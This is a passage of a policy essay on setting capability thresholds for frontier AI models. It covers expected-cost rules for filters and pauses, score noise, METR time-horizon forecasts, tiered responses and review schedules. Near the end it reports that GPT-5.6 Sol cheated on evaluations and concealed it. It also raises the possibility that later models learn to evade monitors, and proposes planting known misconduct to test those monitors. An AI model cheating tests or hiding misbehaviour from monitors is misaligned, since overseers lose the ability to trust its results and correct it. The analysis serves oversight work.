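Let p be the probability that a model is dangerous, F the cost of a false alarm and M the cost of a miss. A developer that acts loses F if the model is harmless, so its expected loss is (1 − p) × F. A developer that does nothing loses M if the model is dangerous, so its expected loss is p × M. Acting is better when:

```
p × M > (1 − p) × F
p > F / (F + M)
```

This is close to a standard Karnofsky sets for tripwires, which is that the expected damage protective measures prevent should outweigh their downsides, including delays to useful applications.

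Suppose that missing a dangerous model costs $15 billion on average, including the cases where nobody misuses it. Suppose also that unnecessary filters on biology questions cost $0.3 billion, mostly in lost usefulness, and that an unnecessary one-year pause costs $5 billion.

| Response | Cost of a false alarm | Cost of a miss | Act if the probability of danger is above |
|---|---|---|---|
| Filters | $0.3 billion | $15 billion | 2% |
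| One-year pause | $5 billion | $15 billion | 25% |

A model that passes the quick test has a 17% chance of being dangerous, which is high enough that the developer should add filters but too low to justify a pause.

The developer should have the filters ready before the test, because the 10% probability is already above 2%. The test can only show that the filters are unnecessary, and only if the model fails it. If the test is saturated, the probability stays at 10% and the filters should stay on. This is the argument for precautionary activation, which Anthropic and OpenAI practiced in 2025. No result on the quick test could justify the pause, so a developer considering a pause would need the limit evaluation.

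M should include only the harm that a response would prevent. If the filters already stop 90% of the harm, a pause can prevent only the remaining $1.5 billion, and the developer should pause only if the probability of danger is above 77%. Evidence about how well the safeguards work can therefore matter as much in deciding whether to pause as evidence about what the model can do.

Nobody knows whether the starting probability is 10%, but the same answer holds for a wide range of values. With these costs, anyone who put the probability of danger above about 1% before the quick test should want filters after a pass, though only someone who put it above about 15% should want a pause. People who disagree widely about the danger can therefore still agree on filters, and they can tell which disagreements they would have to settle before agreeing on a pause.

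### Disagreement over the costs

The harm from a miss is much harder to estimate than the harm from a false alarm. Karnofsky notes that estimates of the damage from COVID-19 run into trillions of dollars, while one estimate puts the damage from NotPetya, a destructive cyberattack in 2017, at $10 billion. He thinks the case for very high damages is probably weaker for cyberattacks than for some of his other tripwires.

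The damage also has to be multiplied by the chance that someone causes it. With a false alarm still costing $5 billion, the threshold for a pause varies enormously:

| View of the danger if nobody acts | Expected cost of a miss | Pause if the probability is above |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10 chance of a $10 billion cyberattack | $1 billion | 83% |
| 1 in 100 chance of a $2 trillion pandemic | $20 billion | 20% |
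| 1 in 10 chance of a $2 trillion pandemic | $200 billion | 2.4% |

Two people could agree on the test results and on how much damage a pandemic would do, but disagree about a pause because one thinks terrorists are ten times as likely to try to cause a pandemic as the other does. Testing the model further wouldn't settle that disagreement.

Someone who expects a miss to end in human extinction may treat the harm as practically unlimited. Their threshold for pausing then falls close to zero, so they should want a pause whatever the tests show. Someone who thinks a pause would cause a disaster by handing the lead to a reckless rival should likewise reject it regardless of the results. A test-based trigger appeals mainly to people between these positions, because a result could change their decision.

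The company that makes the decision also faces different costs from everyone else. Suppose it would lose $3 billion from an unnecessary pause but pay only $0.3 billion of the damage from a miss. If it considered only its own money, it wouldn't pause until it was 91% sure that the model was dangerous. This can happen even if everyone is honest, and it is a good reason not to let the company choose the threshold alone.

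The Frontier Model Forum, which represents the companies, accepts part of this argument. It thinks developers can be open about their thresholds and how they reach decisions, but deciding which risks are acceptable requires public discussion and suitable institutions. This process would give the people who bear the risk a say in the value of M, though it would not produce a correct value.

### Noise in the score

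Even if everyone agreed on a threshold, a model's score could land on the wrong side of it by chance. The standard error of a score s on n independent questions is:

```
SE = √( s × (1 − s) / n )
```

For a score of 80% on 100 questions, the standard error is √(0.8 × 0.2 / 100), or 4 percentage points. The model's true success rate on questions of this kind could easily be from 72% to 88%. Halving the standard error would take 400 questions.

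If the trigger is 80%, a model with a true rate of exactly 80% will score below it about 44% of the time. A developer that ran three versions of the test on that model and reported the lowest score would have an 82% chance of reporting a score below the trigger. A rule therefore has to specify how many times evaluators run the test and how they combine the results.

One remedy is to set the trigger below the level of ability that causes concern. A trigger of 73% would catch a model with a true rate of 80% about 97% of the time, but it would also produce more false alarms. The extra false alarms are usually acceptable if the response is a filter, but less so if it is a pause.

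Adding more questions reduces this kind of error, but it doesn't correct faulty questions. In a January post on the limits of time horizons, METR (2026) said what it would need to measure a model's 99% time horizon, the length of task the model completes 99% of the time. It would need about 300 highly varied tasks for each range of task lengths, with far fewer than 1% of them faulty. If 2% were faulty, even a perfect model would score only 98%, and every model would get a 99% time horizon of zero.

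The standard error also doesn't cover abilities that the testers failed to bring out. *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* (2024) treats test results as lower bounds, because users may find approaches that the evaluators never tried. Safeguards therefore have to cover more than the tests demonstrated, but nobody can be certain how much more. A confidence interval of plus or minus four points can make a score look more certain than it is when most of the uncertainty is about how well the testers drew out the model's abilities.

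### How early to start

A trigger also has to leave time for the response. If a score rises steadily, the margin needed is the rate of increase multiplied by the time the safeguards take to build. For example, if scores rise by three percentage points a month and the safeguards take six months, a developer that needs them in place at 80% should start building at 62%.

Scores can rise too fast for this to work. On ARC-AGI-3, a developer that needed six months to prepare for a score of 50% would have had to start while the best models still scored almost zero.

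Time horizons grow by doubling, so the margin is a ratio rather than a number of points:

```
starting point = H / 2^(L/d)
```

Suppose safeguards must be ready when models reach a horizon of 350 hours, the safeguards take seven months to build, and horizons double every 3.5 months. Horizons double twice in seven months, so work has to start at about 88 hours. If the developer tests its models only every 3.5 months, a model could pass 88 hours just after a test and go unnoticed until the next one. Allowing for that adds another doubling, which lowers the starting point to about 44 hours.

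The calculation assumes that the pace stays the same, but AI may be changing it. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports METR's estimate that Anthropic was improving its models 1.3 to 3 times faster by October 2026. METR also saw no major obstacle to further progress over the following 12 months, though with little confidence. If horizons began to double twice as fast, they would double four times during the seven months of building, and work would have to start at a horizon of about 22 hours even with continuous testing.

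The high end of METR's range may be too high. Infobae reports that METR itself warns that its index covers tasks that are easy to check, and that the earlier period it used for comparison may have been unusually slow. But if faster progress than expected would leave a dangerous model unprotected, while slower progress would only mean finishing the safeguards early, it makes sense to set a margin that allows for faster progress than the central estimate.

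### A two-month limit, worked through

The proposal to halt development at a two-month time horizon brings these problems together. It gives a single number and names the test, but doesn't specify what a month means. Two months of full-time work is about 350 hours, while two months on the calendar is about 1,460. Starting from 16 hours, METR's lower bound for Claude Mythos Preview, and doubling every 3.5 months, the limit would arrive at different times:

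| Meaning of two months | Hours | Doublings from 16 hours | Time until the halt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Working time | 350 | 4.5 | a little over 15 months |
| Calendar time | 1,460 | 6.5 | about 23 months |

Working time is the natural reading, because METR measures how long people spend on tasks. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn't measure it* likewise converts 270 hours into nearly seven full-time weeks. But calendar time better fits the roughly two years of preparation hoped for in the proposal. A company that wanted to delay the halt by seven months could argue for calendar time unless the rule excluded it.

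The doubling time is also uncertain. OpenAI's o1, released in December 2024, had a horizon of about 40 minutes, and Claude Opus 4.6, released 14 months later, had a horizon of about 12 hours. That implies a doubling time of about 3.4 months, close to what the proposal assumes. But METR's interval for Opus 4.6 ran from 5 to 66 hours. The low end implies doubling every 4.8 months and the high end every 2.1 months, so models could reach the limit about 9 to 21 months after a model with a 16-hour horizon.

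Some doublings of the time horizon are harder than others. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) re-analysed METR's data on 228 tasks and 26 models without assuming that difficulty for AI rises steadily with the logarithm of the time a task takes humans. Among tasks that take humans between about 2 and 30 minutes, longer ones were barely harder for models. Going from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases.

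This undermines forecasts that rely on the early part of METR's chart, when models were progressing through that easy range. It weakens the 3.4-month estimate less, because o1 was already past 30 minutes. The larger gap is above 16 hours, where METR's original suite had only five tasks. Nobody knows whether difficulty keeps rising at the same rate up to 350 hours.

METR's three readings for GPT-5.6 Sol were 11.3, 71 and over 270 hours, which are 3%, 20% and at least 77% of the limit when a month is counted in working hours. Depending on the reading, the model would have been far from a halt or close to one. The interval around the middle reading was wide enough to include the limit under either meaning of a month.

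METR relied on other evidence instead of choosing among the readings, and concluded that the model didn't meet OpenAI's Critical threshold for self-improvement. That was a sensible way to handle a failed measurement, but it required the expert judgment that a fixed limit was supposed to replace. METR also warned the public not to treat the evaluation as formal oversight, since OpenAI could legally block conclusions about risk that depended on confidential information.

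It is also unclear how well a two-month reading would reflect a model's ability to do research. METR calls speculation about horizons of months or years "fraught". All the tasks in its human-timed suite were self-contained, while most work that takes people months involves collaboration. Writing a conference paper, the proposal's yardstick for two months, also requires judging which questions are worth asking. Newsroom America reports that models did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments in one of METR's newer tests of judgment.

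On OpenAI's internal research tasks, the 50% horizon was under four hours in October 2026. Even if that horizon also doubled every 3.5 months, it would take nearly two years to reach 350 hours, about seven months longer than a 16-hour horizon on METR's tasks would take. In that case, models would reach the limit about seven months before they could do two months of real research at the same success rate.

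A supporter of the limit could welcome those seven months as a safety margin, although nobody chose their length. If Naam is right that the gap between benchmarks and real work is growing, the halt would come further and further ahead of the danger, and it would be harder to persuade companies to accept it.

### Several tests

Using more than one test can reduce either false alarms or misses. Suppose that evaluators run two quick tests, each of which passes 95% of dangerous models and 50% of harmless ones, and that the tests err independently:

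| Rule | Dangerous models caught | Harmless models flagged | Probability of danger once flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| One test | 95% | 50% | 17% |
| Respond if the model passes either test | 99.75% | 75% | 13% |
| Respond only if it passes both | 90% | 25% | 29% |

Acting when a model passes either test suits a safeguard that imposes little burden, because this rule misses almost no dangerous models. Requiring a model to pass both tests suits a pause, and in the example passing both raises the probability of danger above the 25% that would justify one. But requiring both also misses about one dangerous model in ten, which is a serious drawback if the damage could be catastrophic.

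The gain depends on using different kinds of tests. Two sets of written biology questions will probably give misleading scores to the same models, such as those that can answer questions about the literature but can't guide anyone through a procedure. If the two tests always agreed, a model that passed both would still have a 17% chance of being dangerous. Combining a written test with a laboratory trial, or a time horizon with a measure of how fast research is moving, would be more informative than adding another benchmark of the same type.

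### Several levels of response

A single limit forces evaluators to decide everything on one number. With several levels, the developer can respond cheaply to weak evidence and keep the expensive response for strong evidence. A tiered version of the two-month limit could look like this:

| Time horizon | Which estimate counts | Response |
|---|---|---|
| 44 hours | The highest credible one | Start building safeguards and commission a limit evaluation |
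| 175 hours | The highest credible one | If the safeguards aren't ready, restrict access to the model and test more often |
| 350 hours | The best estimate, supported by a different kind of evidence | Halt development until the safeguards meet a stated standard |

The first level leaves 10.5 months before the halt, enough for seven months of building and a 3.5-month delay between tests. GPT-5.6 Sol would have reached the first level on METR's middle reading and the second on its highest. Since METR judged that the model was not far beyond its rivals, restricting access might well have been a response to a false alarm, but it would have been far less disruptive than a halt.

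Tiers have weaknesses too. Each extra level gives the company another definition to reinterpret, and people may become so used to the lower levels that they expect the top one never to apply. Tiers also give the developer no warning if scores rise from below the first level to above the last between two tests, which is a reason to test during a training run as well as after it.

### When the result is ambiguous

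Anthropic's threshold for AI research is a doubling of the pace of progress, and estimates of the speed-up leave it unclear whether that threshold has been crossed. According to thezvi, Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 5.5 put the speed-up at 1.5 times or more, and six weeks later METR put it close to two.

According to Rodriguez in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?*, Anthropic plans to be monitoring its internal AI development and to have made its models harder to steal by the time it reaches the threshold. These measures are costly, but much less so than a halt. If the chance that the true figure is above two is close to even, it is far higher than the cost rule would require for them. Anthropic therefore has a strong reason to put them in place without waiting for agreement on the figure.

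A rule can make safeguards the default. If evaluators can't tell whether a model has crossed a threshold, the developer must act as though it has until better evidence shows otherwise. This gives the developer a reason to pay for better tests, because uncertainty no longer lets it avoid safeguards. But many of the safeguards will be unnecessary. In the invented example, nine out of ten models that kept their filters after a saturated test would be harmless.

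The same default would be too crude for a long pause, but it can suit a short hold. If a one-year pause costs $5 billion, a four-week hold costs roughly $0.4 billion. Suppose evaluators can use those weeks to run a test that catches 80% of dangerous models, so that the hold prevents $12 billion of the $15 billion in harm. The hold is then worthwhile if the probability of danger is above about 3%. It therefore belongs with the cheap safeguards, provided the test can finish in four weeks, which rules out a limit evaluation that takes a year.

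### Review dates

Thresholds need revision as models and society change. The Frontier Model Forum expects developers to review theirs periodically, to account for new risks from other sources and changes in how much risk society will tolerate. But a company could use a review to loosen a threshold that a profitable model is about to cross.

Scheduling reviews in advance, for example every six months, makes this harder. Between reviews, the company could be allowed to tighten a threshold but not loosen it. It would sometimes have to keep a threshold it knew was too strict, but for six months at most.

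Each review should check whether the test still separates dangerous models from harmless ones. Evaluators could run it on older models that millions of people have used for a year or more without causing the harm in question. If 80% of those models pass, a pass would raise a 10% probability that a new model is dangerous to only about 12%, so the test would be nearly useless as an alarm. A rule could require a replacement test well before then, while both tests still work and evaluators can compare them.

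Time horizons need a similar check when METR adds longer tasks. Fithian recommends reading them alongside plots that show how well the time humans take on a task predicts its difficulty for models. If that relationship breaks down for the longest tasks, a 350-hour time horizon on the new suite may not mean what it did when the rule was written.

### Lifting a restriction

A restriction should end when the reason for it no longer applies, but the evidence needed to end it may differ from the evidence used to impose it. In the invented example, a model that passed the quick test and then failed the limit evaluation had about a 4% chance of being dangerous. That is low enough to end a pause but above the 2% threshold for filters, so the filters should stay.

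Noise is another reason to use different scores for starting and ending a restriction. If a restriction begins at 80% and ends when a retest falls below 80%, almost half of retests will end it for a model with a true rate of 80%. If it ends only below 70%, less than 1% of retests will end it for such a model. Retests should use new questions, because the developer may have trained the model to do worse on the old ones.

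Good safeguards reduce the harm a model can do without changing its abilities, so a pause can also end without anyone showing that the model is harmless. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra with a Critical rating on this basis. In such cases, the rule should state how well the safeguards must work and who checks them. It should also set a date by which someone other than the developer reviews the pause. Without a deadline, a cautious evaluator could keep a harmless model paused indefinitely, because nobody would blame the evaluator for the lost benefits.

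If a developer paused because a model misbehaved, a period of good behaviour is weak evidence that the problem is gone. METR found it reassuring that it and OpenAI could detect GPT-5.6 Sol's cheating and concealment, because this suggested that they would also notice worse tendencies. If later models misbehaved far less, METR could become more worried, because the models might have learned to avoid detection. Before lifting the pause, the developer could plant known examples of misconduct in its records and measure how many its monitors catch.
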